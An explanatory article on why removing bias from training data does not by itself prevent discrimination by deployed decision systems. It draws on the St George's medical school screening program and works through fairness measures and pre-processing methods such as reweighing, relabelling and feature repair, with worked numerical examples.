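# Does removing bias from training data prevent discrimination by deployed AI systems?

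## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a university place or a visit from an inspector. Most of these systems learn from training data, which are records of past cases. Each record has a label, the outcome that the system learns to predict. Sometimes the resulting decisions disproportionately disadvantage people with a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. People then usually suspect the data. Many laws and company policies therefore call for developers to remove bias from training data, on the assumption that a system trained on unbiased data will not discriminate in use. That assumption combines a statistical claim with a legal one, and an early British case involves both.

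### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's in London, began writing a program to screen application forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had about 2,500 applicants a year and rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer, so the first reading largely decided who got in. Franglen, who was one of the readers, found the work slow and hoped that a program would also remove inconsistencies between assessors.

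Franglen built the program by watching the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusting it to match them, according to a report by the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) quotes the report. In 1979 the school had the program and the human assessors screen the same applicants, and the two agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

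To get that match, Franglen had given negative weights to "female" and "non-Caucasian". The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, according to Lowry and Macpherson's 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*. IEEE Spectrum reports a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

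In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw how the weights changed an applicant's score. He asked William Evans, an administrator who was processing forms, to change one applicant's details on the screen. Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that the applicant scored 19 as a male Caucasian, which meant an interview, and 37 as a female non-Caucasian, which meant rejection. A low score is good in Collier's account, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes points being deducted, but the 18-point difference equals its deductions of 15 and three points combined.

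Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, which concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. In Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), part of the official record of Parliament, a minister stated that the school accepted the allegations as proven. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission chose not to serve a formal non-discrimination notice. The school offered places to three people it had earlier rejected.

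Franglen set the program's weights by hand, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, so the program learned nothing by itself. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, nevertheless presents the case as one about training data, as people now often do. The hand-set weights made the discrimination unusually easy to prove, because investigators could see it in the code. A modern model finds its own correlations and may contain no line that mentions sex or race.

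The school tested its program mainly by checking whether it agreed with the selection panel. Because the panel was biased, a program that copied it more faithfully did better on the test and did more harm to the applicants the panel disfavoured. Counting students would not have revealed the bias either. Lowry and Macpherson noted that 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, so on this measure St George's looked like one of the better schools in London.

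### Where bias enters a system, and where cleaning the data can reach it

Data-level debiasing means altering the weights, labels, samples or features of training data before a model is trained on them, to reduce differences between groups. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) classes it as pre-processing, as opposed to methods that change the training objective or adjust a finished model's outputs. Its practical appeal is that a developer can then train any standard model on the data. How much it can reduce discrimination depends on where the discrimination originates, and a deployed system has many possible sources.

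Someone has to choose what an AI system predicts, and that choice can disadvantage a group even when the training data is accurate. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, imagines an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and late trains will delay them more often. A model trained on accurate attendance records will then rank them lower, even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else. The records contain no errors to correct. A developer could still reweight them to shrink the gap, but the model would continue to predict punctuality, the choice that caused the problem.

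The next stage is data collection, where the typical fault is underrepresentation, meaning that a group's share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system will judge. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45 per cent of them came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India, and a model trained on the collection was worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America or Western Europe. Data-level debiasing suits this problem because a developer can gather more cases or give the existing ones more weight. However, proportional sampling is not always enough. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will make up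 about 5 per cent of a proportional sample, which may still contain too few examples of the group for the model to learn from.

Label bias means that the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong or less favourable for one group. For example, when a condition shows up as self-reported pain, doctors misdiagnose or fail to diagnose women more often than men, so diagnoses are a less accurate record of which women have the condition. Random errors matter less because, unlike errors biased against one group, they average out with enough data.

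Suresh and Guttag use two invented engineers to show why the difference between underrepresentation and label bias matters. One engineer has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, trained on human assessors' scores, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve because the new scores reflect the same prejudice among assessors as the old ones.

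Can a developer correct the labels directly? Yes, if somebody knows which ones are wrong. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, express the amount of label bias as a "flip factor":

f = Pr(recorded label is negative | true label is positive, person belongs to the disadvantaged group)

If assessors marked one in five of the qualified women as unqualified, f is 0.2. Researchers set f in an experiment, but nobody has the true labels for a real personnel file to compare with the recorded ones. The correction methods in the literature therefore rely on simplifying assumptions, as Ceccon and colleagues note.

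The features are the facts about each person that the model may use. Some are proxies, which reveal a protected characteristic without naming it. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity where people of different origins live in different areas. A proxy can also combine several features. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company finding that 90 per cent of people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. Deleting the column marked "ethnicity" therefore does little. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it as ineffective. The program at St George's inferred race even though its data had no such column.

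Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to guess the protected characteristic from all the other features. They score this model by the probability that it ranks a random person with the characteristic above a random person without it, so 0.5 means the features reveal nothing about the characteristic and 1 means they reveal it completely. A developer can drop or alter the strongest proxies, but Ferrara warns that changing the data can also destroy legitimate patterns that make the model accurate.

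Training can introduce a fault that balanced data do not fix. Doctors use a blood measure called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and its levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. Suresh and Guttag point out that a single model that treats a given level the same way for everyone may suit no group well, even with equal numbers of patients from each. Adding patients would not solve this, though recoding the features so that they mean the same thing across groups might help.

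Many trained models produce a score rather than a decision, so somebody must choose the threshold above which the organisation acts. Cleaning the training data does not determine that threshold. Lowering it flags more people correctly but also more people by mistake, and error rates may change by different amounts for different groups.

Training data does not control how people use a system once it is deployed. They may follow its advice without thinking, a habit known as automation bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes an observation that humans may come to "rubber stamp" what a computer has prepared because they lack the time or skill to do otherwise. People may also use a system for a task it wasn't built for. Suresh and Guttag mention tools designed to predict reoffending that courts have used to help set the length of sentences. At St George's, according to Lowry and Macpherson, many of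 the staff had no idea what the program contained.

Finally, the people a system is used on may differ from the people in its training data, which is called distribution shift. Data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Retraining on fresh data helps, but the fresh data may reflect the system's own earlier decisions. If a factory monitors one group of workers more closely, it will record more of their mistakes, and those records will seem to justify even closer monitoring. A developer who removed bias from the first data set therefore has to check and clean the next one too, possibly for a different fault.

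So data-level debiasing directly affects sampling, labels and features, partly affects training and retraining, and has almost no effect on the choice of target, the threshold or how people use the result.

### Measuring differences between groups

To find out whether a model treats groups differently, researchers usually start with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's decisions with the correct ones. For example, a hypothetical tax office might use a model to flag returns for inspection. If inspectors then check every return, flagged or not, the office will know which ones contained errors.

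| | Group A (1,000 returns) | Group B (500 returns) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, contains an error (true positive, TP) | 150 | 150 |
| Flagged, contains no error (false positive, FP) | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, contains an error (false negative, FN) | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged, contains no error (true negative, TN) | 720 | 260 |

The common measures are all calculated from these eight numbers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation of a system for flagging welfare applications, gives most of the formulas.

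| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 230 / 1,000 = 23% | 190 / 500 = 38% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 150 / 200 = 75% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 80 / 800 = 10% | 40 / 300 = 13.3% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 80 / 1,000 = 8% | 40 / 500 = 8% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 230 = 34.8% | 40 / 190 = 21.1% |

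Each row can serve as a standard of fairness if we require its value to be equal across groups. Equal selection rates are called demographic parity, or statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues introduced the terms equal opportunity, for equal true positive rates, and equalized odds, for equal true positive and false positive rates. A related standard, calibration, requires that a given score mean the same thing in every group. When the model gives only a yes-or-no flag, calibration requires equal false discovery rates and an equal share of errors among the returns that the model didn't flag.

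Whether the tax office's model is fair depends on the measure. It meets equal opportunity exactly, and its false positive shares are identical, but it fails demographic parity by 15 percentage points, to the disadvantage of group B. A taxpayer with nothing wrong is also more likely to be inspected in group B than in group A. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of people with nothing wrong. That proportion is 80 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so equal shares mean a higher false positive rate in group B. The false discovery rate, however, is higher in group A, which means that people flagged there are more often flagged by mistake. There are mathematical limits on how many of these measures a model can equalise at once.

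Which rate matters more depends partly on what the decision does to people. Hardt and colleagues had in mind decisions that people want, such as the offer of a loan or a college place. For these, a high true positive rate means that most people who deserve the benefit get it. When the decision is whether to inspect someone, equal opportunity ensures only that the model catches the guilty equally often in each group. The false positive rate matters more to innocent people, because it measures how often the model flags them.

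Hardt and colleagues also made two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and accepting unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which equal opportunity always allows. These are good objections, but they depend on the label being right. Ceccon and colleagues observe that demographic parity does not use the label, which makes it useful where reliable labels are hard to obtain.

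If Franglen's program at St George's had copied the panel perfectly, and the school had used the panel's choices as the correct answers, the true positive rate would have been 100 per cent for men and women, and for white and non-white applicants. The program would have satisfied equal opportunity while turning people away because of their sex or race.

Collier ran a different kind of test at the terminal. He changed one applicant's sex and ethnicity, held everything else constant and checked how the score changed. Ferrara describes a more demanding version, counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same if the person's protected characteristic had been different, along with anything else in their record that would have changed as a result. Collier's test worked because sex and ethnicity were fields he could change on the screen, but a model that relies on proxies may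 have no such fields.

### Clean data, a good score and a lawful system

Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The negative weight for "non-Caucasian" in Franglen's program is a clear example.

Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. An employer who ranks applicants by predicted punctuality might be discriminating indirectly if applicants with an immigrant background score lower and the employer cannot justify the rule.

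The duties of British universities under the Race Relations Act already covered both kinds in 1988, as the minister's statement in Hansard makes clear.

These terms distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that the training data are unbiased, that the model scores well on a fairness measure, and that the deployed system does not discriminate in law.

Data are unbiased only relative to some standard, and the choice of standard matters. Suresh and Guttag note that 5 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018 were women. A set of photographs with that proportion would be an accurate sample of the world, but one could still object to an image search that reproduced it. Someone who promises unbiased data might mean accurate records, balanced records, or records of how things ought to be, and a single data set will rarely be all three. Accurate records do not guarantee a good score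 either. The punctuality model had accurate records and would still select fewer people with an immigrant background.

A fairness score applies to one measure, one set of groups, one set of test cases and one source of correct answers, and changing any of them can change the score. It also doesn't show how the model reached its decisions. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causal structures, and different intuitive claims to fairness, can produce identical statistics on every measure of this type. In Ferrara's example of how this can happen, a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another. The effects cancel and the selection rates match, but individual members of the group still face a different rule from everyone else.

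Discrimination law concerns what an organisation did to people, on what ground and for what reason, and a confusion matrix records only part of that. A program that copied the St George's panel perfectly would have passed a test of equal opportunity but still have been unlawful. The tax office's model selects group B far more often than group A, but it may be lawful if the difference results from real errors in the returns and the office can justify how it looks for them.

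## How bias is removed from training data

A hypothetical employer has records of 100 past applicants, 50 men and 50 women. It hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women, and now wants to train a model on these records to recommend new hires. Real records would contain dozens of features, but to keep the arithmetic simple, these contain only two, the applicant's sex and whether their employment history has a gap.

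| | Unbroken, hired | Unbroken, rejected | Gap, hired | Gap, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Women | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The employer hired 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. A developer can use several procedures to remove that 40-point difference before training. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) describes many of the standard ones.

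### Dropping the protected characteristic and its proxies

The simplest procedure is to delete the column that records sex. This guarantees only that the model cannot read sex directly. In the example, the employer hired 40 of the 60 people with unbroken employment histories and none of the 40 people with gaps. If a model learns from employment history alone and recommends everyone whose chance of being hired is above half, it will recommend everyone with an unbroken history. That is 80 per cent of the men (40 of 50) and 40 per cent of the women (20 of 50), so the difference is still 40 percentage points.

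Kamiran and Calders found the same problem in real data. They trained decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions about their features, with and without the protected characteristic. On census records where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was 16.5 percentage points with sex included and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census records, where the model predicts who has a prestigious occupation, dropping sex cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points. How much dropping the column helps depends on how well the other features predict a person's sex.

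Removing a protected attribute such as race can also shift a penalty to another feature. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, imagine loan clerks who set interest rates by salary, some of whom add a surcharge for non-white applicants. A model trained on their decisions without data on race may attach the surcharge to postcode instead. White applicants in the affected postcodes would then pay it too.

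The next step is therefore to look for proxies by training a second model to predict sex from the other features. Employment history in the example scores 0.7 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 that Ceccon and colleagues use, with ties counted as half. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, use a related score, the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of men whom the second model misclassifies as women and the share of women whom it misclassifies as men. In the example, predicting "man" for every unbroken history and "woman" for the rest is wrong for about 20 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, so the balanced error rate is 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip.

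Feldman and colleagues connect this score to the "80 per cent rule", a rule of thumb from the US employment regulator that compares one group's selection rate with another's. Under their version, a model that selects 20 per cent of women fails if it selects 25 per cent of men or more. Suppose someone uses a failing model's decisions to guess sex, calling everyone it selects a man and everyone it rejects a woman. The guesses will be wrong for at most 75 per cent of the men and for 20 per cent of the women, an average of at most 47.5 per cent. So if no model can guess sex from the features with an error rate that low, no model that selects 20 per cent of women can fail the rule. This test is demanding, because features that reveal sex only slightly better than a coin flip can allow a disparity large enough to fail the rule. It also requires a good model for guessing sex, since a weak one may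 miss patterns that the hiring model will find.

Text usually still reveals a person's gender after the obvious cues are removed. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) removed names, gendered words and hobbies from résumés, but a simple word-counting model still guessed gender with a score of 0.75, and a more powerful language model reached 0.82. Removing more words lowered the score to 0.7 without hurting the screening model, but hiding gender completely made the screening model useless. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) found a weaker signal in reference letters for a medical residency programme. Models guessed the applicant's gender with 63 per cent accuracy after the researchers neutralised names and pronouns, and with 60 per cent after they also removed the most telling adjectives, verbs and nouns. Some languages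 need more cleaning. German job titles carry gender (a merchant is a *Kaufmann* or a *Kauffrau*), so *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had to convert such words to neutral forms before testing for subtler cues.

A proxy can also be useful for prediction. In the example, employment history is the only proxy for sex and also the model's only information about an applicant's prospects, so a developer who deletes it has no model left. In practice, developers can search for a compromise. In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to have a law firm investigate its lending model. A 2023 paper by Emily Black and colleagues, which Black and Stoyanovich reprint in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, describes the investigation. The investigators built models from many different combinations of features and measured the racial disparity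 of each. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before they finished.

### Reweighing

Reweighing keeps every record and every feature but makes some records count for more than others. Some authors, including those of *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), spell it "reweighting", and so did Amsterdam when it used the method on a welfare model. Each record gets a weight that depends on the person's group *a* and label *y*:

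w(a,y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a,y)

Each record's weight is the share of the data that its combination of group and label would make up if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it does make up. For example, in hiring records where half of the applicants are women and 40 per cent of all applicants were hired, hired women would make up 20 per cent of the records if sex and hiring were unrelated. If they make up only 10 per cent, each of them gets a weight of 2.

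| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent, for both sexes. During training, a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as a mistake about a hired man.

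This calculation makes the rates in the weighted data exactly equal, but it doesn't identify who was wrongly rejected. All 40 rejected women get the same weight of 0.75, however well qualified they were, because the formula uses only sex and outcome.

Weighting the records doesn't remove proxies either. Among applicants with unbroken histories, those hired now have a total weight of 40 and those rejected 22.5, so the weighted hiring rate is 64 per cent. Among applicants with gaps it is still zero. A model trained on the weighted records with sex left out will therefore recommend everyone with an unbroken history, as it did before. It still recommends 80 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, even though the weighted data show no difference in hiring rates between the sexes.

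With more features, the weights usually have more effect, and Kamiran and Calders found smaller differences in their own tests. But they say only that a model trained on cleaned data is "likely" to discriminate less. *FairReweighing* (2025), which extends the method to numerical labels, proves that a reweighed model will have equal error rates across groups if, among people with the same label, the features are unrelated to group membership. The example violates that condition, since half of the rejected men had unbroken histories but only a quarter of the rejected women did. Even where the condition holds, the proof applies only to the training data, not to next year's applicants.

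Reweighing changes the balance of outcomes within each group but doesn't correct underrepresentation. The weights of the 50 women in the example still add up to 50, and a group that makes up 5 per cent of the records still makes up 5 per cent of the total weight. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of patients treated for opioid addiction, describes reweighing as a way to give more weight to subgroups with limited data, which isn't quite what the formula does.

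The formula is also designed for only one fairness measure, demographic parity. Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, derive other weights aimed at equal opportunity. They show that no single set of weights works for equalized odds, because equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates require different weights.

### Resampling and relabelling

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the records to get the same proportions. In the example, the developer would duplicate hired women until there are 20, cut the rejected women to 30 and the hired men to 20, and duplicate rejected men until there are 30. To select which records to copy or discard, the developer can choose at random or start with the borderline cases, on the theory that discrimination affects those most, but either way the copies add no new information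 about women.

"Resampling" can also mean copying records from the smaller demographic groups until all groups are equally large, which *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) calls "uniform resampling". This addresses underrepresentation, so it would not help the employer, whose records already contain as many women as men.

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes the recorded outcomes themselves. The developer first trains a model on the original data to score how likely each applicant was to be hired. The number of pairs to change is the difference in hiring rates times the number of men times the number of women, divided by the total:

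0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10

The developer then relabels the ten highest-scoring rejected women as hired and the ten lowest-scoring hired men as rejected. Each sex now has 20 hires out of 50.

Unlike reweighing, this procedure singles out individuals, but it relies on scores from a model trained on the biased records. A candidate is therefore "borderline" by the standards of the employer's past decisions. Nobody has checked whether those ten women were qualified or the ten men unqualified.

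Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten invented applicants. One swap of labels equalises the hiring rates of men and women, but it also widens the gap between natives and non-natives. The woman who gains is a native with a score of 40 per cent, and the man who loses is a non-native with a score of 69 per cent. Before the swap, the employer had hired five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives. After it, all six natives are labelled as hired and none of the non-natives are.

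### Repairing features and adding cases

Feldman and colleagues change the features but not the labels, so that nobody can tell from a feature which group a person belongs to. The developer first ranks the people in each group by the feature, such as a test score. Then the developer builds a "median" distribution that lies between the groups' distributions, and replaces each person's score with the score at the same rank in the median distribution.

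In an example invented by Feldman and colleagues, women average 550 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 for both sexes, with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 points and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above the average for their sex, so both scores become 625. The order within each sex stays the same, so an employer or university can still choose the stronger candidates of each. Feldman and colleagues compare this to the Texas rule that admits the top ten per cent of every high school class to the state university.

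Full repair can reduce a model's ability to predict. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, warns that the reduction is large. To limit this loss, Feldman and colleagues also offer partial repair, which moves each score only part of the way. At half strength, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5, so some information about sex remains. They add that a loss of accuracy may be welcome if the model was accurate because it reproduced discriminatory decisions.

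Repair treats each feature separately, so a model can still learn something about sex from a combination of features. After repair, men and women might have identical distributions of salary and of working hours, while long hours are associated with high pay only among the men. The method also needs features whose values have a natural order, and Feldman and colleagues dropped the others from their experiments. Repairing a new applicant's score requires knowing the applicant's group, so the organisation must keep using the protected characteristic after training.

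Another approach is to add an invented copy of each applicant's record, with the sex changed and everything else, including the outcome, left the same. The employer's data would then contain 100 men and 100 women, with 40 hires each, and a model would learn nothing from the sex column. This is a good way to stop direct use of a protected characteristic, but it leaves the link between employment history and hiring intact. Women who apply next year will still have more employment gaps than men, so the model will again recommend 80 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women.

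A more ambitious version would also change whatever else would have been different if the applicant had been of the other sex, perhaps including the gap. This requires a theory of what causes what. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) notes that counterfactual methods depend on explicit causal assumptions and realistic invented cases, and that they work better on tables than on text. Developers can also generate records of entirely new people to fill out a group with few real cases. This can help, but a generator trained on the old records is likely to copy their labels too.

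### What each method assumes about the difference

None of these procedures can determine why the groups differ, so the developer has to decide. Kamiran and Calders give three situations that show how much this decision matters.

Three examples illustrate different kinds of bias in training data. In the first, several interviewers survey hospital patients with vague questions, such as whether a patient is anxious. If the interviewer who covers Eindhoven is quicker to record anxiety, people there will look more anxious than they are. This is a measurement error, and removing it makes the data more accurate. In the second, an employment bureau has records of companies that systematically favoured white men for senior posts. The records correctly show whom the companies hired, but the hiring was unjust. In the third, a bank cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help to repay a mortgage,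 and family support happens to correlate with ethnicity. The difference in risk is real, and a bank that ignores ethnicity will predict risk less accurately. Kamiran and Calders point out that using ethnicity in this way is nevertheless illegal.

Reweighing would treat all of these data sets alike, because its formula uses only the group and the label. Relabelling implies that some people should have had a different outcome, which is why the textbook chapter *Pre-processing Algorithms* describes it as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. Feature repair assumes that a man's rank among men means the same as a woman's rank among women. If the women in the SAT example scored higher because they were better prepared, the repair removes a real difference in preparation. Adding real cases from a small group assumes that the existing labels are correct but the group has too few records.

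Sometimes only part of a difference between groups needs correcting. Grabowicz and colleagues note that in the 1970s, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and the process was judged legal. A developer who reweighed all the records together would remove the whole difference, including the part due to applicants' choice of department. Calculating the weights separately within each department would preserve that part, but deciding to preserve it is also a judgement, because someone might object to how places were divided among departments.

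Developers face the same uncertainty when they judge the result. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the original labels, but they concede that this is debatable when a biased process produced the labels, as at St George's. They kept the original labels because any alternative would have required assumptions about which labels were wrong.

### Other points of intervention and current practice

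A developer can also leave the data unchanged and constrain the training, typically by adding a penalty for differences between groups to the quantity the model minimises. Ferrara writes that this typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness but limits the developer to particular kinds of model. Adjusting the outputs of a finished model requires no retraining, so it suits systems already in use, though it can make the predictions worse. Both approaches act on the model's decisions, whereas debiasing the data ends before the model has made any decisions to check.

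However, they cannot avoid the underlying conflict. In the employer's data, a rule based only on employment history can select men and women at the same rate only if it ignores that history. An output adjustment could equalize the rates by recommending all 20 women with unbroken histories and a random 20 of the 40 such men, but it would then treat men and women with identical records differently. For this reason, Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid using the protected characteristic when making decisions, and most of their procedures use it only during training. Whether the law permits its use in training is a separate question.

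Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used fairness software, 60 of which addressed real-world problems. Of the bias-reduction methods used in those 60, 44.8 per cent were constraints or other changes to training, 37.9 per cent were data-level methods and 17.2 per cent were output adjustments. The data-level methods were resampling, which in their classification includes reweighing, and feature transformations, and none involved relabelling.

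One of the projects looked for ethnic bias in data on the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police. The developer applied reweighing and then recalculated a bias measure on the data set. If that measure is the difference in outcome rates, the data will always pass the check, because reweighing chooses weights that make the difference zero. Finding out whether the reweighing had worked would require training a model on the reweighted data and testing its decisions on people who weren't in that data.

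Poor documentation may be partly to blame for such checks. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) count hundreds of methods proposed over 15 years and warn that a method suited to one context may not suit another. They searched the online documentation of five well-known toolkits for basic facts about each method. For reweighing in AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit, they found no statement of which definition of fairness the method pursues or whether it guarantees anything. Better documentation would help, but *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, argues that developers also have no theory for predicting which change to the training data will produce the model behaviour they want, so they try one and measure what happens.

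## What mathematics shows about cleaned data

Since nobody has the true labels for real hiring records, mathematicians assume a set of true labels, corrupt them in a known way and work out what a learning procedure would recover. Their results are certain only for data corrupted in the way they assume.

### When a correction recovers the best model

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove the most favourable of these results in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Their model fits an employer choosing among applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, where B makes up a share r of the total. Each group has a best possible rule for judging from the features who is qualified. The two rules select the same share of their groups and misjudge any given applicant with the same probability, η, so the groups have the same base rate, or proportion of qualified people.

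Bias then damages the records of group B only:

- A qualified applicant's record stays in the training data with probability β₁.
- An unqualified applicant's record stays with probability β₀.
- A qualified applicant whose record survives gets the label "unqualified" with probability f, the flip factor that Ceccon and colleagues also use.

Ordinary training can fail badly on such data. Suppose η is one third, so that of 90 applicants from group B whom the best rule would select, 60 are qualified and 30 are not. If only a third of the qualified applicants' records survive, 20 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants remain in the data. A learner that minimises mistakes on the records will then reject everyone in group B.

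Blum and Stangl's main remedy is to require the learner to satisfy equal opportunity on the damaged data. The bias hits qualified people at random, so those who remain are a fair sample of the rest. The best rule therefore still has equal true positive rates, and the constraint does not exclude it. Rejecting all of group B, on the other hand, now means rejecting all of group A too, which causes many mistakes if A is large. With enough data, the learner recovers the best rule if two conditions hold:

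(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2f) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2f)] > 0

If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone in both groups makes fewer mistakes on the records than the best rule does, and if the second fails, accepting everyone does so. Both conditions hold, however severe the damage, if group B makes up at most a quarter of applicants, η is below a third, and some correctly labelled records of each kind survive.

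Blum and Stangl compare this constraint with other interventions. In the "Underrepresentation" column, only qualified members of group B are missing from the data. In the "Both together" column, qualified members, unqualified members or both may be missing, and some of the remaining qualified members have the wrong label.

| Intervention | Underrepresentation | Label bias | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
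| Equal opportunity constraint | Recovers, under the conditions | Recovers, under the conditions | Recovers, under the conditions |
| Equalized odds constraint | Recovers, under the conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighing | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |
| Demographic parity constraint | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because the best rule accepts qualified people in group B who are recorded as unqualified. They count as false positives, so the rule appears to have a higher false positive rate in group B, which equalized odds does not allow. Demographic parity excludes the best rule even under simple underrepresentation. If half of each group is qualified and half of group B's qualified people are missing from the data, a perfect rule selects half of the records in group A but a third in group B.

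Reweighing is the only data-level method in the table. Blum and Stangl's version gives more weight to the qualified members of group B until their share matches that in group A, whereas Kamiran and Calders move both groups to the overall average. Blum and Stangl's version works for either fault alone but can fail to correct the two together. Suppose group B has 240 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified, and the features identify those 60 perfectly. Two thirds of the unqualified applicants' records go missing, which leaves 60. Assessors also mislabel half of the qualified applicants, which leaves 30 with the right label. The data now label 30 of 120 people as qualified. This quarter matches both the true proportion and the share in group A, so reweighing changes nothing. But because half of the truly qualified applicants are labelled as unqualified, the learner makes equally few mistakes by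 accepting all the qualified applicants or by rejecting all of group B. Slightly more bias would make rejection the option with fewer mistakes.

This is good evidence that cleaning data can work, and it contradicts the common belief that fairness must reduce accuracy. But the developer has to know which fault the data have and that the true base rates are equal. Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates and for which police arrest them at very different rates. The bias must also affect qualified people at random, which seems unlikely if prejudiced assessors are harsher on candidates with, say, a foreign degree.

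*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) relaxes some of these assumptions. It extends the equal opportunity result to data in which some people are harder to judge than others. It also extends the result to arbitrary data if the model may leave uncertain cases undecided, as long as the best such model already satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides. The paper adds conditions under which demographic parity would work too. Those conditions appear to cover Blum and Stangl's counterexample, so the two papers may apply the constraint to different populations. Sharma and Deshpande say that such simple models of bias cannot represent real historical bias accurately.

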